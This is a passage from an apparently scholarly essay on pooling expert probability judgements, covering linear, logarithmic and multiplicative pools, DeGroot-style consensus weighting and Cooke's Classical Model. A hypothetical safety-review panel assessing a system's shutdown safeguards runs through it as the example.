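Suppose a system has four equally likely possible worlds. It is safe in two of them, a technical safeguard fails in the third, and managers fail to switch the system off in the fourth. The security specialist rules out the technical failure and the human-factors specialist rules out the management failure. Each has three equally likely worlds left, so each gives "safe" a probability of 2/3. If the specialists assess only whether the system is safe, both the linear and logarithmic pools give 2/3. If they assess all four worlds separately, the linear pool still gives 2/3, but the logarithmic pool gives 1, because each failure has a probability of zero from one specialist. Here 1 is correct, since the specialists have together ruled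 out both failures, but the logarithmic pool gives that answer only if the questionnaire lists the two failures separately.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that with more than two possible worlds, only linear pools satisfy both unanimity and eventwise independence. Their result doesn't help a panel that pools only the top claim, because that claim has just two worlds, and the logarithmic pool then satisfies both axioms too.

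The theorem also requires each assessor to have the same weight for every event, which is awkward when the assessors come from different fields. Suppose the security specialist gives 0.95 to "safe", 0.04 to technical failure and 0.01 to management failure, while the human-factors specialist gives 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. If the panel follows each specialist on their own subject and averages them on "safe", its probabilities are 0.775, 0.04 and 0.35, which sum to 1.165 instead of 1. The panel could instead set the two failure probabilities first and give the remaining 0.61 to "safe". In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (2014), Dietrich and List develop a general approach of this kind, in which the group's probabilities for basic events constrain the rest.

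External Bayesianity is the requirement that updating the assessors' opinions and then pooling them give the same result as pooling them and then updating. If Pᴸ is what an opinion P becomes after Bayesian updating on evidence L, then

F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

Suppose the developer holds an emergency drill and the managers fail to switch the system off in time. This result has probability 0.2 if the safety claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. If the assessors hear about the drill before they report, their probabilities fall to 0.826, 0.692 and 0.273, and the linear pool gives 0.597. If they report first and the decision-maker then updates the pooled 0.817, she gets 0.527. A developer with bad news would therefore do better to release it before the assessors report. Dietrich and List object to this kind of manipulation. It isn't possible with a logarithmic pool, which gives 0.614 in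 both cases.

Logarithmic pools satisfy both unanimity and external Bayesianity, but so do some variants whose weights depend on the opinions. Mathematicians have added axioms that leave only logarithmic pools. Dietrich and List consider those axioms technical and arguably not compelling in their own right.

The multiplicative pool has an axiom of its own, individualwise Bayesianity. Here, only one assessor learns the new evidence, and it should make no difference whether that happens before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards:

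F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴸ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only ones that satisfy this.

No pooling formula can have all of these properties. With more than two worlds, only linear pools satisfy both unanimity and eventwise independence, and a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one assessor has all the weight. Such a "dictatorship" satisfies all three axioms, which is a good reason not to choose a pool by counting the axioms it satisfies. It fails individualwise Bayesianity, because it ignores anything the other assessors learn.

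Averaging can also lose some judgements that all the assessors share. Suppose one assessor thinks each of two safeguards has a 0.1 chance of failing, another thinks each has a 0.5 chance, and both regard the failures as independent. The average chance that each safeguard fails is 0.3, so if the failures were still independent, both would fail with probability 0.09. But the assessors' own figures for a double failure are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, so the averaged figures no longer treat the failures as independent. Logarithmic and multiplicative pools don't preserve independence in general either. Dietrich and List think a pool need not preserve accidental judgements of independence, but should preserve those that reflect how causes work.

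### Shared and private evidence

Which axioms are reasonable depends on what the assessors know. Suppose they all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If they all arrive at 0.90, nobody has further evidence that could justify a higher figure, so unanimity makes sense. External Bayesianity also makes sense, because any new evidence reaches everyone. Dietrich and List recommend a logarithmic pool in this situation.

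Dietrich and List recommend a multiplicative pool when the assessors share only some background knowledge and each has also seen separate evidence. If the assessors started from a low prior and each found a different reason to move to 0.90, the group has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be above 0.90. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be a fair procedure, but not that it makes the best use of what the assessors know in either situation.

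A review panel is probably somewhere in between. All three assessors read the same safety case, which favours the logarithmic pool, which gives 0.864. But the human-factors specialist may be the only one who knows of executives who delayed a shutdown at another firm. Dietrich and List say that when some but not all members share a piece of information, neither pool is right and the group needs a more complicated formula. To use that formula, the panel would have to know which assessor relied on which information, and it has no meta-expert to tell them.

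Roussos argues that various theoretical reasons for choosing a pool are irrelevant to realistic policymaking. He cautiously recommends the linear pool for a policymaker who can't judge the experts.

### What a weight means

Suppose the panel gives the security specialist a weight of one third. One interpretation of this weight is the probability that the specialist is the assessor to believe. If there is exactly one such assessor, and each is equally likely to be that person, the rules of probability give the linear pool, whose result is 0.817.

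But if the weights are the probabilities that each specialist is right, they should change when evidence arrives. The human-factors specialist thought a failed drill more likely than the others did, so the failed drill is evidence that this specialist is right. By Bayes' rule, the weights change from one third each to 0.25 for the security specialist, 0.28 for the evaluation specialist and 0.47 for the human-factors specialist. Applying these weights to the updated opinions gives 0.527, the same result the decision-maker got by pooling first. The linear pool fails external Bayesianity because it keeps the weights fixed.

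A weight could also represent a share of the information. Suppose two assessors each watch ten different emergency drills and report success rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The decision-maker starts with every success rate equally likely, which is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. With the reports, she has in effect seen 16 successes in 22 drills, so she gives the next drill a 0.727 chance of success. This is a linear pool with a weight of 10/22 on each report and 2/22 on her prior of 0.5. If one assessor had watched a hundred drills, that assessor would deserve a much larger weight even without better judgement. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* takes a similar approach and derives weights for people who share a prior but have seen different data.

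Finally, a weight can represent bargaining power. Three institutions might each appoint an assessor and agree to weight the three opinions equally. Nobody has to know who is the better judge, and a member can accept the result on the group's behalf while privately disagreeing. Such a panel can defend 0.817 as a fair settlement, but fairness is no reason to believe that the claim has a probability of 0.817, and a regulator who has to decide whether people will be safe needs a probability she can believe.

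### Letting the assessors weight one another

The assessors can also choose the weights themselves. DeGroot (1974) proposed such a scheme, and Lehrer and Wagner (1981) used it in a theory of how groups reach consensus. Each assessor divides a total weight of 1 among the panel members, including themselves, and these weights form one row of a matrix W. Each assessor then replaces their probability with the weighted average given by their row, and repeats this with the panel's new probabilities. If p is the original list of probabilities, the list after k rounds is Wᵏp.

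In the table below, the order is security, evaluation and human factors.

| Who trusts whom | Rows of W | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Each assessor trusts only themselves | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Everyone trusts everyone equally | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.817 for all |
| Security and evaluation trust only each other and themselves; human factors trusts only themselves | (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0.925, 0.925, 0.60 |
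| Everyone gives everyone some weight | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.879 for all |
| The same, but human factors trusts only themselves | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 for all |

If each assessor gives weight only to their own opinion, no one changes their opinion and there is no consensus. If every assessor weights all the opinions equally, they reach the plain average after one round. In the fourth row, the opinions converge on a weighted average, with weights of 3/7 each for the security and evaluation specialists and 1/7 for the human-factors specialist.

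The last row shows a serious weakness, which is that one stubborn assessor can decide the panel's answer. The human-factors specialist refuses to give weight to anyone else, while the other two each give this specialist a weight of 0.1. In every round those two move a little towards the specialist's figure of 0.60, and eventually they reach it. A stubborn security specialist could bring the whole panel to 0.95 in the same way.

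It's also unclear why anyone should average more than once. By the second round, each opinion already includes the others, and nobody has learned anything new about the system. An assessor who has already taken a colleague's view into account could reasonably stop averaging, although Lehrer argued that rationality requires people to revise their beliefs this way.

The scheme requires every assessor to judge every other, which this panel's members can't do. If they admit that and give everyone equal weight, they get the plain average; otherwise they may go by reputation. Roussos cites Aspinall's argument that when participants in a Delphi panel know who the others are, they often move towards the supposedly leading experts instead of the strongest arguments. He also cites the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that discussion makes a group more objective only if, among other things, its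 members have equal intellectual authority. If reputation sways people in discussion, it will probably also sway them when they fill in a row of W. The panel could find out whether its members' ratings of one another match their accuracy only by scoring the members on questions with known answers.

### Averaging against conditioning

A Bayesian decision-maker conditions on the reports, meaning that she updates on them by Bayes' rule. Could this ever amount to taking an average?

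*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) considers experts who share the decision-maker's view of the world but know more than she does, so she would adopt any one expert's probability if she heard from nobody else. It shows that a linear pool of such experts' probabilities can't have only positive weights.

A short argument shows why for two experts. Let their reports be p and q, and suppose that after hearing both the decision-maker adopts wp + (1−w)q, with w strictly between 0 and 1. After hearing only p, her probability is p. A coherent person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to end up with, so

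p = wp + (1−w) × E(q | p)

where E(q | p) is the report she expects from the second expert, given the first. This means E(q | p) = p, and by the same reasoning E(p | q) = q. It follows that E(pq) equals both E(p²) and E(q²), so the expected value of (p−q)² is zero and the two experts always agree. Averaging is therefore coherent only when there is no disagreement to resolve. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, credits Gallow and Bradley with independent proofs that averaging is incompatible with conditioning.

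The emergency drills show where the problem comes from. Suppose the two assessors again watch ten drills each, but report their own probabilities for the next drill instead of success rates. If they start from the same prior as the decision-maker, they report 10/12 and 7/12, or 0.833 and 0.583. The evidence hasn't changed, so the right answer is still 0.727, but the plain average of the two reports is 0.708. The formula that produces 0.727 gives each report a weight of 6/11 and the prior a weight of −1/11. Both reports include the prior, and the negative weight removes the extra copy.

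Weatherson's main objection applies to the logarithmic pool too. He imagines an urn of 50 marbles, half of them white. Someone secretly marks one marble and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert who counts seven white marbles in the jar gives a probability of 0.7 that the marked marble is white. The nine unmarked marbles then go back into the urn and are replaced by nine new random draws, and a second expert also counts seven white. A listener who hears 0.7 twice can work out what both experts saw, and should give a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. If the second expert had looked at the original jar, the right answer would be 0.7. The linear and logarithmic pools give 0.7 in both cases, because they use only the reported probabilities and ignore how the experts' evidence is related.

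In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues call it "synergy" when opinions reinforce each other in this way. They criticise linear averaging for ruling synergy out. The multiplicative pool allows it. In *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss a multiplicative rule that, for opinions about objective chances, in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

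Averaging can also spoil calibration. When two of Weatherson's experts with separate jars both say 0.7, their average is 0.7, but the marble is white about 84 per cent of the time. McAndrew and colleagues report Ranjan and Gneiting's general result that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is necessarily too spread out. Statisticians have proposed ways to recalibrate the average, but a panel would need a record of outcomes to know how much to adjust it.

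People who favour pooling can reply that the impossibility result applies to experts whose opinions the decision-maker would adopt outright, and that she may not trust any member of a safety panel that much. When the assessors reported success rates for the drills, she moved only part of the way towards each report, and Bayes' rule itself gave her a linear pool with positive weights.

The logarithmic pool can also match the Bayesian answer under restrictive conditions, which Baccelli and Stewart describe in *Support for Geometric Pooling*. The assessors must share a prior over possible worlds and learn only that some of those worlds are not the actual one. The specialists who each ruled out one kind of failure met these conditions, and pooling over all four worlds gave the right answer. But each specialist had to report a probability for every world, and a panel that asks only about the top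 claim doesn't collect those probabilities.

Dietrich and List add the practical objection that it is unclear where the Bayesian's many probabilities would come from, or how a group could agree on them. Weatherson replies that a rough estimate can be enough. For two experts with a prior of 0.5, he suggests mixing the logarithmic and multiplicative answers according to the proportion of their evidence that is independent. If the experts give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the logarithmic pool gives 0.929 and the multiplicative pool gives 0.994. If half of the evidence is independent, the mixture is 0.962. This is hardly more difficult than averaging, but someone still has to estimate how much of the evidence is independent.

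The Bayesian models also help little when experts know the same things, have heard each other's opinions and still disagree. In Weatherson's examples, two people who look into the same jar always give the same probability. He calls the case of experts who agree to disagree the biggest open question for his approach. Bradley (2007), in *Taking Advantage of Difference in Opinion*, notes that people may differ because they have different information or different skills of judgement. Three specialists who have read the same safety case and talked it through may well differ in their judgement. The case for a pool is stronger for them, though partly because the Bayesian models help so little.

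### Do equal weights express ignorance?

People often defend equal weights by saying that nobody knows which assessor is better. Critics reply that equal weights treat the assessors as equally good, which nobody knows to be true.

The defence partly works for the linear pool, much as it did for exchangeable assessors. Suppose the decision-maker is sure that one of the three assessors deserves complete trust but has no idea which. She gives each report a one in three chance of being the one she should adopt, so her own probability is the average of the three, 0.817.

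She can't defend the logarithmic pool's 0.864 this way. If she is equally unsure whom to trust, her answer is still 0.817. To get 0.864, she has to believe that each report deserves a third of the weight on the log-odds scale, which is a claim about the assessors.

The result of equal weighting also depends on whether the panel weights assessors or bodies of evidence equally. If the regulator adds a second security specialist who also says 0.95, the linear pool rises from 0.817 to 0.85, even though both security specialists may have relied on the same evidence. If the original panel instead gives equal weight to each body of evidence, and the security and evaluation specialists relied on the same tests, their average of 0.925 counts as one opinion and the result is 0.763. Nobody had to rank the assessors to get these figures, but whoever chose or grouped them influenced the result.

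Even the defence of the linear pool assumes that the reports give no clue about whom to trust. In another of Weatherson's examples, one expert sees a jar of twenty marbles, including the marked one, and reports the probability that the marked marble isn't black, to the nearest tenth. Someone then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the jar to the other expert, who knows more because fewer marbles could be the marked one. The listener hears both reports but doesn't know which expert saw the jar first. If the reports are 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.75, but the right answer is 0.9. An expert who reported 0.9 from the full jar would have seen at most three black marbles, but the other expert would have needed to see four among the remaining ten to report 0.6. The listener can therefore tell from the reports alone that the expert who said 0.9 saw the jar second and knows more.

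## Weighting assessors by their scores on test questions

In the marble puzzle, the listener can work out who knows more because she knows how each expert got the evidence. A review panel seldom knows that, but it can ask its assessors other questions, check their answers and give more weight to those who did well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, turned this idea into a method called the Classical Model in the late 1980s. In his view, a panel can use measured performance in place of a meta-expert.

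Cooke calls his aim "rational consensus". Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the parties commit in advance to a way of combining opinions and then accept the result, even if it matches nobody's own view. Cooke requires that anyone can inspect the data and calculations, that observations can count against an assessor, that assessors have a reason to say what they believe, and that nobody prejudges the assessors. He argues that anyone who accepts these conditions but rejects the method should say what further condition the method breaks. A developer whose favoured expert gets little weight can still object that the test questions were the wrong ones, but both sides can then examine those questions.

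### Seed questions and quantiles

The analyst first chooses seed questions, usually about quantities in the assessors' own field. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which 48 experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

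Nobody expects an expert to know that figure, so each one gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 100, 250 and 600 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true number is below 100, an even chance that it is below 250, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below 600. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The true value, 200, falls in the second interval.

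According to Hanea and Nane, the best seed questions come from the same subject as the real ones and have answers that nobody can look up yet, such as figures in an official report due next month. Past data that the experts don't know will also do. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 seed questions, more than the eight to ten Cooke originally recommended.

### The calibration score

Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that fall in an assessor's four intervals. If the assessor is well calibrated, these shares should be close to p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Relative entropy measures how far they are from it:

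I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum, and the total is zero if the shares match p exactly. With N seed questions, the calibration score is

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

where χ²₃ is a random quantity that follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is a p-value, which here means roughly the chance that a well-calibrated assessor would do at least this badly through bad luck. Cooke now prefers the name "statistical accuracy", because engineers took "calibration" to mean that he adjusts the experts' answers.

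Suppose an assessor answers ten seed questions and the true values fall 0, 5, 5, 0 in the four intervals. Then I(s, p) = 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.11, and the score is 0.55. An overconfident assessor sets the limits too close together, so the true values might fall 3, 2, 2, 3. In that case

I(s, p) = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751

which gives 15.0 after multiplying by 20, and a score of 0.0018.

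| True values in the four intervals | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 16.0 | 0.0012 |

The first row shows the best possible score with ten questions. A perfect match is impossible because it would require half a true value in each of the outer intervals. In the last row, every true value fell between the assessor's outer limits, but the assessor always set the median too high and so scores even worse than the overconfident one.

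### From scores to weights

An assessor could be well calibrated by giving very wide limits to every question, which would help nobody. The information score therefore measures how concentrated the answers are. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the whole range that an assessor's four intervals take up, the score for one question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

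For a percentage between 0 and 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the distance between the limits roughly doubles the information score in this example. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions. When a question has no natural range, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every assessor's answers and the true value, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. This makes an assessor's information score depend partly on the other assessors' answers.

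Each assessor's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then uses the weights to average the assessors' probability distributions, which gives a linear pool. To choose the cutoff α, the analyst tries each assessor's calibration score as the cutoff, scores the resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another assessor, and keeps the cutoff whose pool scores highest. In a variant called item weighting, the information score for each question replaces the average across questions, so assessors can reduce their own weight on an unfamiliar question by giving wider limits.

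Imagine that the three assessors of the cyber case answer ten seed questions, with these invented results.

| Assessor | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Evaluation specialist | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 0.275 |
| Human-factors specialist | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.303 | 0.720 |

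The security specialist's answers contain twice as much information as the human-factors specialist's, but the security specialist's calibration score is about 300 times lower, so they get only 0.5% of the weight. Assessors can't gain much weight by sounding certain, because information scores seldom vary by more than a few times, while calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds or thousands.

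If the panel applied these weights to the safety claim, the linear pool would fall from 0.817 to 0.684. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove the security specialist's weight and hardly change the pool. A cutoff of 0.2 would leave only the human-factors specialist, and the pool would be 0.60. This weighting assumes that people who are better at estimating quantities are also better at judging whether a claim is true.

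Hanea and Nane argue that an assessor with zero weight still contributes, because everyone's answers help to set the range. In one study of ice sheets, removing an expert whose weight was zero lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. However, that expert's opinion on the real question still counts for almost nothing.

### What the Delft studies show

Few methods for combining opinions have as much data available as the Classical Model. By 2006 analysts had used it in 45 professional studies, and Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens published the results as the Delft database. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects that included volcanoes, flight-crew error and the spread of carp in Lake Erie. By 2020 the newer set had grown to 49 studies, with 530 experts and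 580 seed questions.

Only 140 of the 530 experts had calibration scores that would pass the usual 5 per cent test, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the paper by Cooke and colleagues. A well-calibrated expert should pass that test about 19 times in 20. Most panels had one or two members who passed, but the best and worst calibration scores on a panel generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

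Pooling corrects much of this even without performance weights. Hanea and Nane scored three pools for each of 74 studies from the database, one with equal weights and two with performance weights. Only 6.7 per cent of the pools scored below 0.05. Averaging adds spread, which helps when the experts' limits are too narrow.

Performance weights add to this, at least on the questions used to set them. A pool's combined score is its calibration score multiplied by its information score. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gave a higher combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The score was typically 3.4 times as high (a geometric mean, as are the other typical ratios here). But this comparison is in-sample. The analyst has already used the answers to choose the weights, so performance weights ought to score higher.

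The weights matter less to someone who wants only a best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared three predictions of each seed quantity. The plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times that of the median of the equally weighted pool. Equal weights therefore increased the typical error by only about 13 per cent (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement over the plain average came from asking the experts for full distributions and pooling those.

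### Beyond the seed questions

A panel cares about the questions whose answers it doesn't know. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions other than those used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) replied that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised. Usually nobody learns the answers to the real questions, so researchers set aside some seed questions, work out the weights from the rest, and check how well the pool predicts the answers to those they set aside.

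Clemen tested the weights by removing one seed question at a time. In a preliminary, non-random sample of 14 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in nine. If each method were equally likely to win, performance weights would do at least that well about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but no significant difference in 40. Colson and Cooke report large differences between some of Lin and Cheng's scores and those in the published database.

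Cooke also objected that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of heads, another gives it 0.2, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the results, the weights are equal and the pool gives heads a chance of 0.5. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the pool gives the removed tail a chance of only 0.32. Removing a head likewise lowers the pool's chance of heads to 0.32. Over ten tosses, this makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it should.

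The bias in this example arises because one toss can multiply an expert's relative weight by four. A panel should worry about weights that unstable, however it tests its experts.

Later researchers removed more questions at once. Cooke split the seed questions in half for the 13 panels that had at least 16 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues used every possible split for 62 studies. Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the other 20 per cent. With ten seed questions, this means calculating the weights from eight and testing them on the other two, for all 45 possible splits.

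| Test | Wins for performance weights | Typical ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 9 of 14 studies | – |
| Cooke, two halves | 20 of 26 comparisons | – |
| Eggstaff, every split | 45 of 62 studies | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80 per cent | 26 of 33 studies | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80 per cent | 42 of 49 studies | 1.63 |

The 49 studies include the 33, and the older tests share data as well, so the rows of the table are not separate confirmations. Cooke is also an author of the last two, which both use Eggstaff's program. Still, the advantage of performance weights is hard to dismiss as chance. If the two kinds of weighting were equally good, performance weights would win at least 26 of 33 studies only about one time in a thousand.

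The advantage of performance weights over equal weights is much smaller than the in-sample results suggest. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score fell from 3.4 on the questions that set the weights to 1.44 on the others. The advantage also varied widely between studies. Performance weights scored more than seven times as high as equal weights in a study of flight-crew error, but less than half as high in one on surgical procedures, where they had scored better in-sample.

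Performance weights don't improve calibration on questions other than the seed questions used to set them. In the 49 studies their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. Their combined score was higher because their distributions were narrower. Cooke and colleagues think this is worth a small loss of accuracy, since doubling the information roughly halves the width of the 90 per cent interval. That makes sense for someone estimating the cost of an invasive fish, but a safety regulator may care more about how often the true value falls outside the interval, which makes the case for performance weights weaker.

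Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies. In the others, some experts were consistently better across the seed questions, though shuffling can't show whether they were also better on the questions the studies were meant to answer.

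### Few questions and unstable weights

With ten seed questions, a single answer can matter a great deal. Suppose one true value that fell just below the evaluation specialist's lower limit had fallen just above it. The specialist's counts would be 1, 4, 3, 2 instead of 2, 3, 3, 2, and the calibration score would rise from 0.10 to 0.31. Without a cutoff, and with everyone's judgement of the system unchanged, the specialist's weight would rise from 0.275 to 0.54 and the panel's probability for the safety claim from 0.684 to 0.763.

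Something similar happened in a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight was 0 with some sets and 1 with others. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights. Colson and Cooke found that weights become much more stable as the number of questions grows, which is one reason they used 80 per cent of the questions to set them.

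When economists combine forecasts, a plain average often predicts as well as a weighted one, because errors in estimating the weights offset the benefit of weighting.

The calibration score is also rough when there are few questions. Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square distribution fits poorly with ten questions. They describe two experts who gave the same answers except that four of the first expert's medians were exactly right. A true value that equals the median counts as falling in the second interval, so the first expert's counts across the four intervals were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score was 0.39. The other expert scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences when both scores are above about 0.05. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so having more accurate medians would leave the first expert with roughly half the second's weight.

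*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of accuracy, including the chi-square test, to 6,864 estimates from 49 Classical Model studies and found that the measures behave differently. An assessor's weight may therefore depend on which measure the analyst chooses.

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report honestly on each question. Cooke designed the weights so that, in the long run, experts can expect their best score only by stating probabilities that match their beliefs. But the calibration score depends on the whole set of answers. An assessor could set the median absurdly high on five questions and absurdly low on the other five, with limits wide enough to contain every true value. Five true values would then fall between the lower limit and the median, and five between the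 median and the upper limit. This assessor would get the same calibration score as the honest human-factors specialist.

Colson and Cooke defend scoring the whole set of answers because adding up separate scores for each question also has flaws. If an expert gives a coin of unknown make an even chance of heads on every toss, the usual scoring rules give the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. This is a fair objection to scoring questions separately, but an analyst should still check individual answers for signs of gaming.

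Performance weighting often gives weight to very few experts. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, item weights gave all the weight to the best-scoring expert. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in studies where one expert received all the weight. On the questions the researchers set aside, the typical ratio over equal weights was 2.0 in those studies and 1.4 in the rest. When a panel has one outstanding member, relying on that person seems to work well.

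Excluding assessors who score below a cutoff can harm a safety review more than most studies, because the members may know about different things. The best-scoring assessor might be a security specialist who has never thought about whether managers will delay a shutdown. If the cutoff removes the human-factors specialist, the panel loses the only assessor who takes that problem seriously. For studies that span several disciplines, Hanea and Nane suggest a balanced set of seed questions or separate panels, but they note that nobody yet knows how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects.

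The scores also don't cover everything a meta-expert would know. They measure each assessor separately, so two specialists who relied on the same faulty test can both score well and keep their weight. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best calibration score, but pooling their answers produced a worse result than any of them alone. Removing one of the three restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlations between the experts' answers were responsible, but they don't know which kind.

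### Claims that are true or false

A safety claim has no 5% or 95% quantile, only a single probability from each assessor. Cooke has a version of the calibration score for this, which Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, examine. The analyst sorts an assessor's probabilities into ten bins, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, and uses the middle of each bin as its stated probability. If bin i contains nᵢ claims, with a stated probability pᵢ, and a share sᵢ of them prove true, then

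I(sᵢ, pᵢ) = sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1−sᵢ) ln((1−sᵢ)/(1−pᵢ))

calibration score = P(χ²₁₀ ≥ 2n₁I(s₁, p₁) + … + 2n₁₀I(s₁₀, p₁₀))

There are now ten degrees of freedom, one for each bin. The information score is now based on the entropy of the stated probabilities, which is low when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

This version needs many more seed questions. A single quantity tests three of an assessor's numbers, but a claim tests only one, and a claim rated at 0.95 will nearly always prove true whether the right figure is 0.95 or 0.90. If an assessor gives 0.95 to ten claims and all ten are true, the likelihood ratio favouring a true rate of 0.95 over 0.90 is only 1.7. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that both nᵢpᵢ and nᵢ(1−pᵢ) should be at least 4. The top bin would therefore need 80 claims that the assessor considers about 95 per cent likely. Meeting the rule in all ten bins would take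 288 claims, but they expect most studies to manage tens of questions at best.

A proposed replacement for Cooke's formula avoids the chi-square approximation by comparing the total number of claims that proved true with the exact distribution of that total for a well-calibrated assessor. A test of it used forecasts of geopolitical events from the 84 participants who had answered at least ten questions. The versions often gave different scores. One participant who answered 29 questions scored 0.84 on Cooke's formula and 0.95 when simulations replaced the chi-square distribution, but 0.23 on the new score.

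Hanea and Nane acknowledge that their score is unstable near the top of its range. More seriously, it compares only the total number of claims an assessor expects to be true with the number that are, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. An assessor who gives a probability of 0.95 to ten claims that all prove false, and 0.05 to ten that all prove true, expects ten true claims and gets ten, and so would score a perfect 1.

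The evidence for performance weights comes almost entirely from questions about quantities, so it is uncertain how much of it applies to true-or-false claims. In the Delft studies, performance weights did better on questions that weren't used to set them because they produced narrower distributions, and a true-or-false claim has no distribution to narrow. In their 2021 chapter, Hanea and Nane say there is no reason to expect someone who does well at one kind of question to do well at another. They cite two studies in which people's performance at giving quantiles was, if anything, negatively related to their performance at judging how quantities depend on one another.

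A panel can sometimes avoid the problem by expressing the claim in terms of a quantity. Suppose the safety case requires that managers would delay an emergency shutdown in fewer than 10 per cent of emergencies. Each assessor could give quantiles for that percentage. A human-factors specialist who answers 2, 10 and 40 gives the claim a probability of 0.5, and a security specialist who answers 1, 4 and 10 gives it 0.95. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the linear pool gives 0.635. The analyst could then use the version of the Classical Model that researchers have tested most, if enough similar percentages have known values to serve as seed questions.

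## Estimating expertise from the answers themselves

Some psychologists and statisticians think assessors' answers can show who knows more, even when a panel has no suitable seed questions. The analyst can ask each assessor to predict what the others will say, or can look for assessors who tend to agree with the rest across many questions. Neither approach requires questions with known answers or requires assessors to rate each other.

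### The surprisingly popular answer

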